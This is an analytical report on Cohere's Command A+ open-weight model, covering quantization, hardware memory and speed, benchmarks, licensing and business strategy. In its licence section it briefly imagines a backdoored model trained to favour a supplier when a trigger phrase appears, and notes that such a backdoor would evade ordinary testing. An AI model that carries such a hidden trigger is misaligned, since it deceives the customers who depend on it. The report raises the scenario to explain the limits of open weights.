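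For Command A+, Cohere went further and trained the compressed model to copy the original, using quantization-aware distillation. The original model, the "teacher", takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The compressed "student" does the same, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's. In its April post on a related 4-bit format, Cohere gives the quantity to minimise as KL(softmax(z_t) ‖ softmax(z_s)). Here z_t and z_s are the teacher's and student's raw scores, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

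If the teacher gives three candidate tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 60%, 25% and 15%, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.15), or about 0.023. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. Both models rank the same token first, so comparing only their top choices would show no difference, but over thousands of tokens the student would pick less likely tokens more often than the teacher.

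Rounding complicates this kind of training, which depends on finding out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the result. A tiny change usually leaves a rounded weight the same. Cohere's software handles this in a common way, rounding the weights when the student makes its predictions but ignoring the rounding when it works out how to adjust them. Small adjustments add up until a weight rounds to the next value.

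Cohere says that the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Command A+ differ negligibly in quality. Experiments in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) also support the method, which restored several of Nvidia's Nemotron models to nearly their 16-bit accuracy.

### What an H100 does with a 4-bit model

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which can't do arithmetic on 4-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia added that ability in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. Cohere nevertheless lists two H100s as enough to run the 4-bit version.

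This works because the weights only have to be in 4 bits while they are stored in memory. Cohere's April post describes the process on Hopper for a similar format. The GPU fetches a block of 4-bit weights and their scales, expands them to 16 bits in its small, fast working memory, and multiplies them there, so it never keeps a full 16-bit copy of the model. On chips older than Blackwell, vLLM does the same with NVFP4 and leaves the activations uncompressed, so on an H100 the model that Cohere calls W4A4 has 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations.

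On an H100, storing weights in 4 bits gives the customer the full memory saving but only part of the speed gain. Smaller weights still help a lot when the GPU spends most of its time fetching them, as it does with one or two users. When it spends most of its time multiplying, as with long prompts or many users, 4-bit storage doesn't make it faster, and the extra conversion step can slow it down. vLLM displays a warning, which a user posted in *Your GPU does not have native support for FP4 computation*, that this method "may degrade performance for compute-heavy workloads".

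Cohere has a faster method for Hopper GPUs such as the H100, which can multiply 8-bit numbers directly. It uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and was up to 58% faster at processing prompts and up to 45% faster at generating text than with 16-bit activations. But none of the three versions of Command A+ that Cohere offers for download uses this format, so an organisation that downloads the 4-bit model for its H100s doesn't get this speedup.

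Some users have run the model on even older hardware. One reported on the page for Cohere's *command-a-plus-05-2026-fp8* that this 8-bit version produced gibberish on four A100s, the generation before the H100, while the 4-bit version worked. Cohere replied that it had not seen the problem when testing the 8-bit version on H100s and B200s, and that it suspected a fault in the substitute method vLLM uses on A100s. Another user, posting on the page for Cohere's *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, ran the model on eight RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020. The model could call tools through one chat program but failed every time through a coding program. These are isolated reports, but they suggest that customers with older GPUs can often use the model if they have someone who can deal with such faults.

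### What fits in 160 gigabytes

At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model's 218 billion weights take up 436 gigabytes. The user coder543, who converted the model for software that runs on personal computers, lists a 16-bit file of 407 gibibytes (437 gigabytes) in *command-a-plus-05-2026-gguf*. The model needs about 218 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and at least 109 at 4 bits. Two 80-gigabyte H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory in total.

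The 4-bit version of Command A+ takes up well over 109 gigabytes. Each group of 16 weights needs an 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight, so the 206 billion weights in the 128 experts take up about 116 gigabytes. If the other 12 billion weights all stay at 16 bits, they add 24 gigabytes, for a total of about 140.

Other evidence suggests a slightly lower total. Red Hat (2026) found that NVFP4 made Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, about 3.3 times smaller than at 16 bits. The same ratio would bring Command A+ to 132 gigabytes. Cohere's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 126 billion stored values for the 4-bit version. Most take up one byte (two 4-bit weights or one scale), and the 16-bit weights take up two, so the total must be somewhat over 126 gigabytes. The table uses 135 as a middle estimate.

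| Version | Weights | Fewest H100s | Memory left | Fewest B200s | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 (640 GB) | 204 GB | 4 (720 GB) | 284 GB |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 (320 GB) | 102 GB | 2 (360 GB) | 142 GB |
| 4-bit | about 135 GB | 2 (160 GB) | about 25 GB | 1 (180 GB) | about 45 GB |

The GPU counts are Cohere's minimums, and the memory left is the difference between the other two figures. Six H100s would have enough memory for the 16-bit version, but operators usually split a model evenly across two, four or eight GPUs.

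The 25 gigabytes that Command A+ leaves free on two H100s have to hold the key-value cache for every conversation in progress and the software's working memory. Command A+ has nearly twice as many weights as Command A, which at 8 bits left 49 gigabytes free on the same hardware.

The number of requests that fit depends on how much cache each one needs. Command A needed about 2 gigabytes for a request of 8,000 tokens and 14 for one of 128,000. Command A+ may need a different amount, because cache size depends on the number of layers and how much each layer stores per token. If it needs the same amount and the software takes 5 gigabytes, the remaining 20 would hold about ten 8,000-token requests at once, or one 128,000-token request.

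The model's reasoning also takes up this space, because it goes into the cache along with the prompt. Under the same assumptions, every 1,000 tokens beyond the first 8,000 add about 0.1 gigabytes. An agent that reads 8,000 tokens and then writes 16,000 tokens of reasoning would need about 3.6 gigabytes by the end, and only five such agents would fit.

If each request takes a minute and the system handles ten at a time, it can complete at most 600 an hour, and waits would become annoying well before it reached that limit. Like Command A on the same hardware, Command A+ could therefore serve a few hundred occasional users, but not a department where everyone has an agent running all day.

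Four H100s running the 4-bit version would have 320 − 135 = 185 gigabytes of memory free, about seven times as much as two, because the weights are still stored only once. Two GPUs are therefore a sensible way to try the model or serve a small office, but expensive per user. Cohere gives paying customers specific requirements for the type and number of GPUs and the connections between them. For a large organisation, those requirements will probably be well above the published minimum.

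### Why the model isn't 4.4 times as fast

Command A+ uses 25 billion weights per token, while Command A uses all of its 111 billion, 4.4 times as many. Yet Cohere reports that Command A+ generates at most 63% more tokens per second than Command A Reasoning, a model the same size as Command A, when both run at the same numerical precision. The wait for the first token is at most 17% shorter.

One reason is that, besides processing weights, a GPU has to do other work for every token: search the cache, exchange results with other GPUs and start many small programs one after another, each with a short delay. In the similar model that Cohere measured in April, loading the chosen experts took about 30% of the time.

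If reading the weights for one token takes 4.4 milliseconds in Command A and 1.0 in Command A+, and everything else takes 4.4 milliseconds in both, then Command A needs 8.8 milliseconds per token and Command A+ needs 5.4. Command A+ is then 63% faster overall, even though it reads the weights 4.4 times as fast. These times are invented to match Cohere's result, but speeding up only part of any process speeds up the whole by less.

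Serving several users at once reduces the advantage further. With a dense model such as Command A, the GPUs read all 111 billion weights once and use them for every request in the batch. In Command A+, different requests use different experts, so the GPUs read more of the model as requests are added. Cohere counted how many experts its similar model needed on average. The table's weight counts are calculated from that average and the estimate of 1.6 billion weights per expert.

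| Requests at once | Experts needed, of 128 | Weights read in Command A+ | Compared with Command A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 billion | 23% |
| 4 | 25 | 53 billion | 48% |
| 16 | 59 | 108 billion | 97% |
| 64 | 96 | 167 billion | 150% |

With 16 requests, the GPUs read about as many weights for Command A+ as for Command A, and with 64 they read 50% more. Command A+ still needs much less arithmetic for each token, which matters more at heavy loads, when the GPUs spend longer multiplying than reading weights. Its advantage probably shrinks at moderate loads and grows again at heavy ones. The 63% figure is the maximum across the loads Cohere tested, so most customers should expect less.

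Cohere measured these speeds on a server with eight B200s, not on two H100s, using coding problems with prompts of about 3,000 tokens and answers of up to 8,000. Splitting a model over eight fast chips makes reading the weights very quick, so other delays make up a larger share of the total time. On two H100s, a single user might therefore see a gain over Command A of more than 63%, though at a lower absolute speed, but a customer choosing hardware would have to test this.

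### Further gains in speed

On the same server, using 4-bit weights and activations increased output speed by up to a further 47% and cut the wait for the first token by up to another 13%. VentureBeat reports that the 4-bit version produces 375 tokens per second at a light load, with the first token arriving after 113 milliseconds. At that rate, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take 53 seconds. VentureBeat attributes the 63% gain to the 4-bit version, but Cohere reports that gain separately from the 4-bit improvement.

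If both gains peaked at the same load, the combined speed would be 1.63 × 1.47 = 2.4 times the old speed, or 140% more. Cohere's documentation reports up to 110% more throughput and 30% lower latency than Command A Reasoning. The 110% is probably the combined gain, with the two gains peaking at different loads.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation further by having a small model propose the next few tokens, say three, which Command A+ checks in one pass. Command A+ keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and generates the next token itself. Because every token is either accepted or generated by Command A+, the quality of the text doesn't drop. The method saves time because the GPU has to fetch the weights for each pass anyway, and with few users it has plenty of unused capacity for the extra arithmetic.

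In Cohere's April measurements, each pass produced 2.73 tokens on average. For a single user, checking the guessed tokens took 1.25 times as long as an ordinary pass, and guessing them took about 0.15 of a pass more, so the model ran 2.73 / 1.40, or 1.95, times as fast as normal. With two users, checking took about 1.54 times as long as an ordinary pass, and the speedup fell to about 1.6 times, close to the 1.5 to 1.6 times that Cohere gives for Command A+.

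Checking several tokens in a mixture-of-experts model can mean loading more experts, because the tokens may need different ones. For a single user, four tokens needed about 20 experts, compared with eight for one token. The number would have been higher, but neighbouring tokens tend to share about three of their eight experts. With a few dozen users, the GPUs are already loading most of the experts, so checking adds little. With very many users, the GPUs have no spare capacity and the gain disappears.

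Cohere later built software that adjusts the number of guesses to the load. Cohere's *Hardware-aware dynamic speculative decoding* (2026) reports that it helped Command A at heavy loads but made almost no difference to Command A+. For Command A+, the software used three guesses at nearly every load and five for 16 to 32 simultaneous requests, but the extra two didn't increase speed because the model rejected too many of them. The basic start-up command on the model card doesn't turn on speculative decoding, so a customer that copies it unchanged will miss the speedup speculative decoding provides.

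Command A+ also has a new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Cohere reports efficiency gains over the previous one of 20% for Arabic, 18% for Japanese and 16% for Korean. If that means 20% fewer tokens for Arabic, the same answer takes 20% less time at a given number of tokens per second, the 128,000-token limit holds 25% more text, and each conversation needs less cache. Speeds in tokens per second don't include this gain, so they understate how much faster Command A+ is for an Arabic-speaking user. Tokenizers are usually less efficient in such languages than in English, so this is one of the more useful improvements for governments outside Europe and North America.

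### How a citation points to its source

According to Cohere, Command A+'s knowledge ends on 1 April 2025, more than a year before its release. It has to get anything newer from documents or tools, which makes its citations more important.

Command A+ can cite its sources as it writes. It puts tags before and after a phrase. The closing tag gives the number of the tool call that supplied the information and the position of the relevant result, both counted from zero. A phrase can have several sources, even from different tool calls.

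For the purchasing employee who wants to end the contract with Norvik, the model might first search the contracts and get three passages, the second of which sets the exit fee at 8% of outstanding orders. It would then call the purchasing system, which would return a total of €600,000 for those orders. The model would write that leaving would cost €48,000 and tag that amount with call 0, result 1 (the contract passage) and call 1, result 0 (the order total). North or another program can turn the tags into links, so that the employee can open both sources and redo the calculation.

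This is more helpful than a list of documents at the end of an answer because it ties a particular figure to the evidence for it. It works best if each result is short. If the search had returned the whole contract as one result, the tag would point to all of it and the employee would have to find the clause herself.

A tagged statement can still be false, because the model generates the tags in the same way as the rest of its text and can cite the wrong passage or misread the right one. Citations are also optional, and the model adds them only where it can connect a phrase to a tool's result. VentureBeat therefore overstates the feature when it writes that the model links "every factual claim" to its source. A statement from the training data may have no tag, and an employee could easily overlook it in an answer with many citations.

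## How well Command A+ performs

The results Cohere published with Command A+ mostly compare it with Cohere's own earlier models. They help existing customers decide whether to upgrade, but new customers also need to know how Command A+ compares with the other models they could install. The table gives Cohere's results and a mathematics score from VentureBeat. The earlier model is Command A Reasoning in the first three rows and Command A Vision in the last three, which involve images.

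| Test | Task | Earlier model | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Fix a phone customer's technical problem | 37% | 85% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete difficult jobs by typing commands to a computer | 3% | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 57% | 90% |
| MMMU | Answer university-level questions about images | 65.3% | 75.1% |
| MathVista | Solve mathematics problems that include pictures | 73.5% | 80.6% |
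| CharXiv reasoning | Answer questions about charts | 46.9% | 52.7% |

In τ²-Bench Telecom, one language model plays the support agent and another plays the customer. Both can take actions, so the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting on the phone. Software then checks whether the phone works. Opper, which sells access to many models, reports on its *Command A+* page that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, gave Command A+ a slightly lower score of 81%.

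A jump from 37% to 85% is large, but other models had already scored higher before Command A+ came out. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports a score of 98% for GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Cohere's two most striking gains were on this test and Terminal-Bench Hard. Less than a month later, in June 2026, its independent assessor, Artificial Analysis (2026), replaced both with harder tests that "better separate frontier models".

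Terminal-Bench Hard includes jobs such as modernising a COBOL program and recovering a password. A model gets credit for a job only if its work passes every check. Artificial Analysis also found that Command A+ scored about 25%, or roughly 11 of the 44 jobs. In April, the three best open-weight models had scored between 43% and 46%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 61%.

Command A+ also scored 63% on MMMU Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten possible answers per question. Artificial Analysis got the same result, which puts the model between two small proprietary ones, Claude 4.5 Haiku at 59% and GPT-5.4 nano at 65%. CharXiv is probably the most relevant image test for an office that wants to read charts in reports, and it is the one on which Command A+ improved least.

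Cohere also reports gains on two multilingual tests. One uses AIME problems that Cohere translated into Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The other, WMT24++, covers translation in 50 language varieties, and another AI model scores the results. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so the first test shows whether the model understood a problem in those languages, but not how well it writes in them. Neither test involves tools, so they can't show whether Command A+ still has Command A's weakness as an agent in languages other than English.

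### The tests inside North

In Cohere's tests inside North, Command A+ improved on Command A Reasoning by 20% at answering questions about connected files and by 32% at analysing spreadsheets. The memory score rose from 39% to 54%.

Cohere doesn't specify whether the 20% and 32% are relative gains or percentage points. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Command A+'s spreadsheet score as 45% on its *Cohere Data Analysis* page. If the 32% is relative, Command A Reasoning scored about 34% (45 / 1.32), and the gain was about 11 points. If it means percentage points, the older model scored 13%. The relative reading seems more likely because that is what "improved by 32%" usually means. Without a similar score for question answering, the 20% can't be checked in the same way.

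A language model graded all three tests. Such graders can give higher scores to long or confident answers, and Cohere's announcement doesn't include the grader's name, how often it agreed with people, or the number of questions. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without Cohere's questions and files, and they can't tell how a rival model would have done. Cohere could easily run the tests on rival models, since North now lets customers bring their own.

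### Which open models it outperformed

Cohere's boldest comparison with competitors is its claim that Command A+ scored 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, "outperforming other leading open models". The announcement doesn't name those models, and the claim's footnote is about the Nvidia software Cohere used for training.

Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) confirms the score of 37 from its own tests before the release. The tests used version 4.0 of the index, which gave equal weight to agent tasks, coding, science and general ability. The table compares Command A+ with other open-weight models available in May 2026, all scored on version 4.0. It leaves out the largest models, which would need far more hardware.

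| Model | Developer | Total weights | Index score (v4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax, China | about 230 billion | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 284 billion | 47 |
| Command A+ | Cohere, Canada | 218 billion | 37 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | 128 billion | about 37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | 31 billion | about 37 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, US | 120 billion | just below 37 |
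| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 117 billion | below 37 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral, France | 119 billion | 27.8 |

The two Chinese scores come from China AI Map's *Model matchup*, which reproduces the index, and the figure for Mistral Small 4 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026). The Decoder judged Command A+ roughly level with Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B.

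Cohere's claim is false if it includes Chinese models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the ten highest-scoring open-weight models at the end of April all came from China, and the top two each scored 54. Command A+ was at or near the top among models from outside China, though Gemma 4 31B did about as well with a seventh as many parameters.

VentureBeat acknowledged that Command A+ trailed the Chinese models on the index and in coding, but argued that comparing them directly misses Cohere's main selling point, hardware efficiency. That is a fair point about DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose 284 billion weights, at 4 bits each, need at least 142 of the 160 gigabytes on two H100s, leaving very little room for anything else. The argument is weak for MiniMax M2.7, which is close to Command A+ in size and so needs roughly as much memory.

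### A model that often declines to answer

Command A+ came first on one independent measure, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. This test consists of factual questions from a range of professional fields, which models must answer without documents or decline. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it declined. Command A+'s rate was 14%, about 3 percentage points lower than the next-best model's, but it answered only 9% of all the questions correctly.

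That is 90 correct answers per 1,000 questions. Of the other 910, the model got 14%, or about 127, wrong and declined to answer the remaining 783. The headline score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which gives −37 per 1,000, or about −4%, the figure Artificial Analysis published. Command A+ has the lowest hallucination rate because it declines so often, but when it did answer, it was wrong almost six times out of ten.

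Kimi K2.6, one of the leading Chinese open-weight models at the time, had a hallucination rate of 39% and a headline score of +6. By the same arithmetic, it gave about 325 correct answers, more than three times as many as Command A+, and about 265 wrong ones, twice as many as Command A+.

For an assistant that works from a company's files, Command A+'s caution is probably more useful than Kimi's knowledge. The files supply the facts, and "I don't know" is more useful to an employee than an invented exit fee. However, AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether Command A+ is equally cautious when it answers questions about a contract it has been given. The earlier Command A didn't always decline to answer when its documents lacked the information.

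Command A+ scored 53% on a test of reasoning over texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to Opper. An employee who asks it to combine information from several long reports should expect to check the result.

### Why 37 became 6

By November 2026, Command A+'s score on the Intelligence Index had fallen to 6, although the model hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the index's tests with harder ones and moved to version 5.0 in October. Its *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+* shows a score of 13 shortly before that move. Raschka, a researcher who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

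Muse Ember, a low-cost proprietary model from Meta, is 30 points ahead of Command A+ when both are scored on the same version of the index. Its November score of 36, reported by Artificial Analysis (2026), looks close to the 37 in Cohere's announcement only because the two scores come from different versions.

The scores below are from November 2026 and use version 5.0 or 5.0.1, which regraded only one of the nine tests. Most of the open-weight scores come from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ("Comparison of Open-Weight Models").

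| Model | Developer | Total weights | Open weights? | Index score (v5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | not public | No | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | Yes | 46 |
| Muse Ember | Meta, US | not public | No | 36 |
| Tencent Hy4 | Tencent, China | 774 billion | Yes | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion | Yes | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion | Yes | 32 |
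| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594 billion | Yes | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion | Yes | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | Yes | 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, US | 120 billion | Yes | 14 |
| Command A+ | Cohere, Canada | 218 billion | Yes | 6 |

The scores of Command A+'s old rivals fell too. Mistral Medium 3.5, which matched Command A+ in May, now scores 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析*. Most of the models that easily beat Command A+ in November are newer, and some are much smaller.

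Even the score of 6 slightly overstates how well Command A+ performs. A model that declined every question and attempted no tasks would score 5, because it would never hallucinate and the hallucination measure carries 5% of the index's weight. Command A+'s hallucination rate of 14% adds 0.05 × 86 = 4.3 points to its score. Correct answers to factual questions add about 0.9, and a set of very hard academic questions adds 0.5. Based on the component scores that Opper lists, everything else adds about half a point.

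The index is therefore almost useless for judging what Command A+ can do in an office, because the model scores close to zero on most of its tests. The individual tests of office work are more informative:

- **GDP.pdf** asks questions about long professional documents, such as a lawyer or an engineer might have to read. Command A+ passed 1% of them.
- **AutomationBench** gives an agent jobs in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other business software. Command A+ scored 2%.
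- **AA-Briefcase** sets tasks from office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files. Command A+'s rating was 356, on a scale that sets GPT-5.5 at a medium level of effort to 1,000.

Command A+ scored only 1% on GDP.pdf, but it may still get most of an answer right, because an answer passes only if it meets every grading criterion. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or almost 13 per task. If a model met each criterion 70% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pass only 0.7^12.75, or about 1%, of the tasks. At 90% per criterion, it would pass 26%. A mostly correct answer is useful to an expert who checks it, but dangerous to rely on unchecked.

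Command A+'s score of 2% on AutomationBench is harder to excuse, because the benchmark gives partial credit. An agent's score on each task is the percentage of goals it achieved, or zero if it broke a guardrail, which is a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. Command A+ therefore achieved very little, broke guardrails often, or both. North's agents do similar work in similar software, and although North's autonomy policies could block some forbidden actions, they can't make the model complete its tasks.

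Command A+ would beat GPT-5.5 in about 2% of comparisons on AA-Briefcase, going by the usual formula for converting such ratings into win rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* rates Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,781 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,672, so Kimi is fairly close to the best proprietary models on this test.

Command A+ uses relatively little compute. Artificial Analysis measured 53.9 million output tokens for the whole index, compared with a median of 104 million for large open-weight models. The model took 3.5 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13.5. Some of this saving may come from stopping before tasks are finished, which also reduces the number of tokens. The listed cost of $0.00 per task reflects the price on Cohere's own interface, and customers who host the model themselves still have to pay for GPUs.

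### Does control cost too much?

These results may matter little to Cohere's customers. Most office work consists of finding a clause, summarising a report or drafting a reply in the approved style, and a company that must keep its files on its own machines doesn't need a model that can do research in physics. The results could matter more if better models take on a growing share of office work, because a customer that insists on control would then have to accept that its own model can't finish some of those tasks.

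How much the gap matters depends on how often the local model fails where a better one would succeed. Suppose an office gives its assistant 1,000 tasks a month, and each failure takes up 20 minutes of an employee's time. If the local model fails 300 times and a hosted frontier model fails 100 times, keeping control by using the local model adds about 67 hours of work a month. If the tasks are simple lookups and both models fail 50 times, it adds none. A customer can't tell which case applies to them from a 59-point difference on the index.

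Another problem with the second reading is that Command A+ doesn't represent every model a customer can control. Open-weight models as a whole kept up with proprietary ones in mid-2026. In June, the best open-weight models scored 44 on version 4.1 of the index, 12 points behind the best proprietary model then available. In August, the best proprietary model scored 63. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that two open-weight models had reached 53, 10 points behind. A grading update between June and August moved most scores by less than a point. Command A+ fell behind both groups because downloaded weights don't improve until their developer releases better ones.

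A better open-weight model need not be expensive to run. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 to Command A+'s 6, though it takes 29 minutes per task. It takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it fits on a single H100. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be expensive, because its 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each need 1.4 terabytes, or at least 18 H100s before any cache. DeepSeek improved V4 Flash by 10 points in July without changing its architecture, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so customers could upgrade without buying new hardware. Customers that won't use Chinese models have fewer options, but those that can afford the extra GPUs could use Inkling 2 Small or Mistral Large 4, which both do far better than Command A+.

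An air-gapped ministry can't connect to Claude Fable 5.2, so that model's score of 65 is irrelevant to it. The ministry's alternatives to Command A+ are another open-weight model or leaving the work to its staff. A bank with some freedom to use hosted models could choose one of those instead, or split its work between models, as Canada's CANChat did by offering models from several companies.

The evidence favours the first reading for simple questions about documents, and the second for agents on long jobs. Command A roughly matched the leading hosted models of early 2025 in Cohere's document tests, and Command A+ should be at least as good. But Command A+'s scores on AutomationBench and AA-Briefcase are too low for an organisation to trust it with long jobs. CoreWeave's support agent fits this division, since it fills in a ticket for an engineer to check.

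A customer could test this by running the same tasks on Command A+, on a stronger open-weight model and on a hosted frontier model, using files of its own that it is allowed to send out. The purchasing department from the earlier example might start by asking for the exit fee in the Norvik contract. It could then ask which of 200 supplier contracts allow early termination and have the model calculate the savings in a spreadsheet. Finally, an agent could update the purchasing records and draft the notices, sending them only after a manager approves.

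People should grade the results without knowing which model produced them, and the department should run each task several times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next run. An office that works in German or Arabic should run the test in that language, since the Intelligence Index is mostly in English. If Command A+ falls behind only on the supplier comparison and the notices, the department can keep it for lookups and decide whether those two jobs justify a larger model. If it also gets the exit fee wrong more often than the other models, its low hardware needs are a poor reason to choose it.

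## June to November 2026: what Cohere sells once the weights are free

Cohere released the weights of Command A+ on 20 May 2026 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets companies test the model and use it commercially without paying or asking permission. VentureBeat reported that Cohere had not released a language model on such terms before. Cohere therefore has to earn its money from related products and services, including hosting, search models and a new version of North.

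### What the licence allows

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, copy and sell the model for any purpose. The permission has no end date, and Cohere can't withdraw it from anyone who follows the license's conditions. Even if Cohere took the files offline, a ministry that already had a copy could keep using it and pass it on to other ministries.

The licence's conditions are light. Anyone who distributes the model has to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. They may charge for an adapted version or keep its weights secret. The licence also covers any Cohere patents that the model itself uses, but a company that sues someone by claiming the model infringes a patent loses that protection. It gives no right to use Cohere's trademarks. It also gives no warranty, so a company that downloads Command A+ can't expect support or compensation if the model goes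 wrong.

Earlier Command models came with much tighter terms. The OSAI Index (2025), a database that tracks the openness of AI models, lists Command A Reasoning under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence with an acceptable use policy. The Command A+ download has no such policy, but Cohere says its Usage Policy applies when Cohere runs the model.

### Run, control and adapt

In its technical announcement, Cohere (2026) wrote that engineers need models they can "run, control, and adapt themselves". The released files help engineers a great deal with running the model and less with controlling and adapting it.

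To run Command A+, a user needs the weights, two H100s or one B200, and a free program such as vLLM. The licence also lets users convert the model for other software, as coder543 did, instead of waiting for Cohere to support it.

A customer with its own copy of the model controls which version to use, when to change it and who may see the logs. In its press release, Cohere (2026) also promised "zero hidden backdoors" and full visibility into the model's behaviour. Open weights can't guarantee this, because nobody can read 218 billion numbers as they would read source code. If someone had trained a model to recommend a particular supplier whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, a customer could try 100,000 ordinary prompts without noticing. There is no sign that anybody did this to Command A+, but a customer has to trust Cohere that nobody did.

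Cohere has not released the training data, which would make some of these checks easier, or the training code. Command A+ is therefore an open-weight model, although Cohere calls it open source. Without the data, a customer can't find out whether it included the answers to a public benchmark or trace a strange bias to its origin.

Adapting the model takes more hardware than running it. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores each weight along with the direction and recent history of its changes. For Command A+, that comes to about 3.5 terabytes, which requires at least 44 H100s.

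Low-rank adaptation needs less hardware because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. A 10,000 by 10,000 table has 100 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many. The 16-bit version of Command A+ fits on eight H100s with about 200 gigabytes to spare, which should be enough to train these corrections on moderately long texts.

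The customer then has to make the adapted model fit on two GPUs again. Cohere made its 4-bit version match the original through a long distillation process that few customers could repeat. They could instead use a simpler compression method and accept some loss of quality, or load the small correction tables alongside Cohere's 4-bit model if their software allows it. A ministry probably needs only one good engineer to get Command A+ to write in its own style, but if it wants to teach the model a new language, it will more likely need to pay Cohere or someone else.

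### Early downloads

On 4 June 2026, 15 days after the release, Hugging Face showed 84,700 downloads of the 4-bit version and 20,100 of the 16-bit version. A week later, Cohere's Hugging Face page showed 86,400 and 22,700.

These counters appear to cover the previous month, so both pairs of figures should include everything since the release. If so, downloads of the 4-bit version fell from about 5,600 a day in the first 15 days to about 240 a day in the following week. Such counters can lag, which may exaggerate the drop, but the pattern still looks more like curiosity at launch than steadily growing use.

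Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of customers. An automated system may fetch the same files every time it starts, while a ministry with an air-gapped network might download them once for thousands of employees. Download counts exclude copies that other people converted and published.

### Why give away a product

The federal government's purchases illustrate the licence revenue Cohere gave up by making the weights free. In November 2025, Shared Services Canada paid C$339,000 (C$300,000 before tax) for a one-year licence for Command A. It can now replace that model with Command A+ for free. Ottawa appears to pay C$600 per user for North, so Cohere would need 500 North users to replace the C$300,000. Four months after buying Command A, Shared Services bought 2,000 North licences.

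Giving away the weights makes sense if most customers behave like Shared Services. By May 2026, businesses could already use open models from OpenAI and DeepSeek without paying, so charging for Command A+ would have driven many of them elsewhere. An open licence also strengthens Cohere's argument about sovereignty, because customers keep the right to use the model without renewing a contract. And it is easier to sell North to an engineer who has already installed Command A+ than to one who has never tried it.

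But it puts an important part of Cohere's business at risk. Sacra's *North Private Deployment for Regulated Enterprises* repeats its estimate that about 85% of revenue comes from private deployments, and describes North as extending that business from models to the workplace software that runs on them. Some of that revenue must come from customers that buy only a model, and Cohere now offers those customers a free alternative.

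Rival hosts can profit from the release too. Microsoft offers the model as a managed, paid service under the name *Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026*. FriendliAI, another host, lists the 8-bit version with Cohere's usage instructions. Microsoft may well share revenue with Cohere under a separate agreement, but Apache 2.0 doesn't require any host to do so. Cohere's own API competes with these services, and Cohere lists Command A+ among the models it charges for by the token. Artificial Analysis recorded a price of zero there, which probably reflects free access with usage limits.

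Cohere and the French company Mistral both sell private deployments and customisation to businesses that want an alternative to American suppliers. Mistral released its first model under Apache 2.0 in 2023 and later kept some of its stronger models for paying customers, while Cohere began with restricted licences and later opened its main model. Mistral also has a public chat assistant and has invested in its own data centres, so it can earn money from customers who don't install its models. Cohere has neither, so it depends more on selling North to companies.

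### Model Vault and other people's models

Model Vault, the hosting service that Cohere launched on 28 January 2026, is for customers that want a private model without running it themselves. Cohere's *Introducing Model Vault* (2026) describes one use, in which a company keeps North in its own cloud account and Cohere manages the models.

The service now also hosts open models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and others, according to Cohere's *Supported Models*. These include several of Mistral's smaller models, so Cohere profits from Mistral's open weights just as others can profit from Command A+. A customer that finds Command A+ too weak for a job can pay Cohere to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores 33 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 6 for Command A+.

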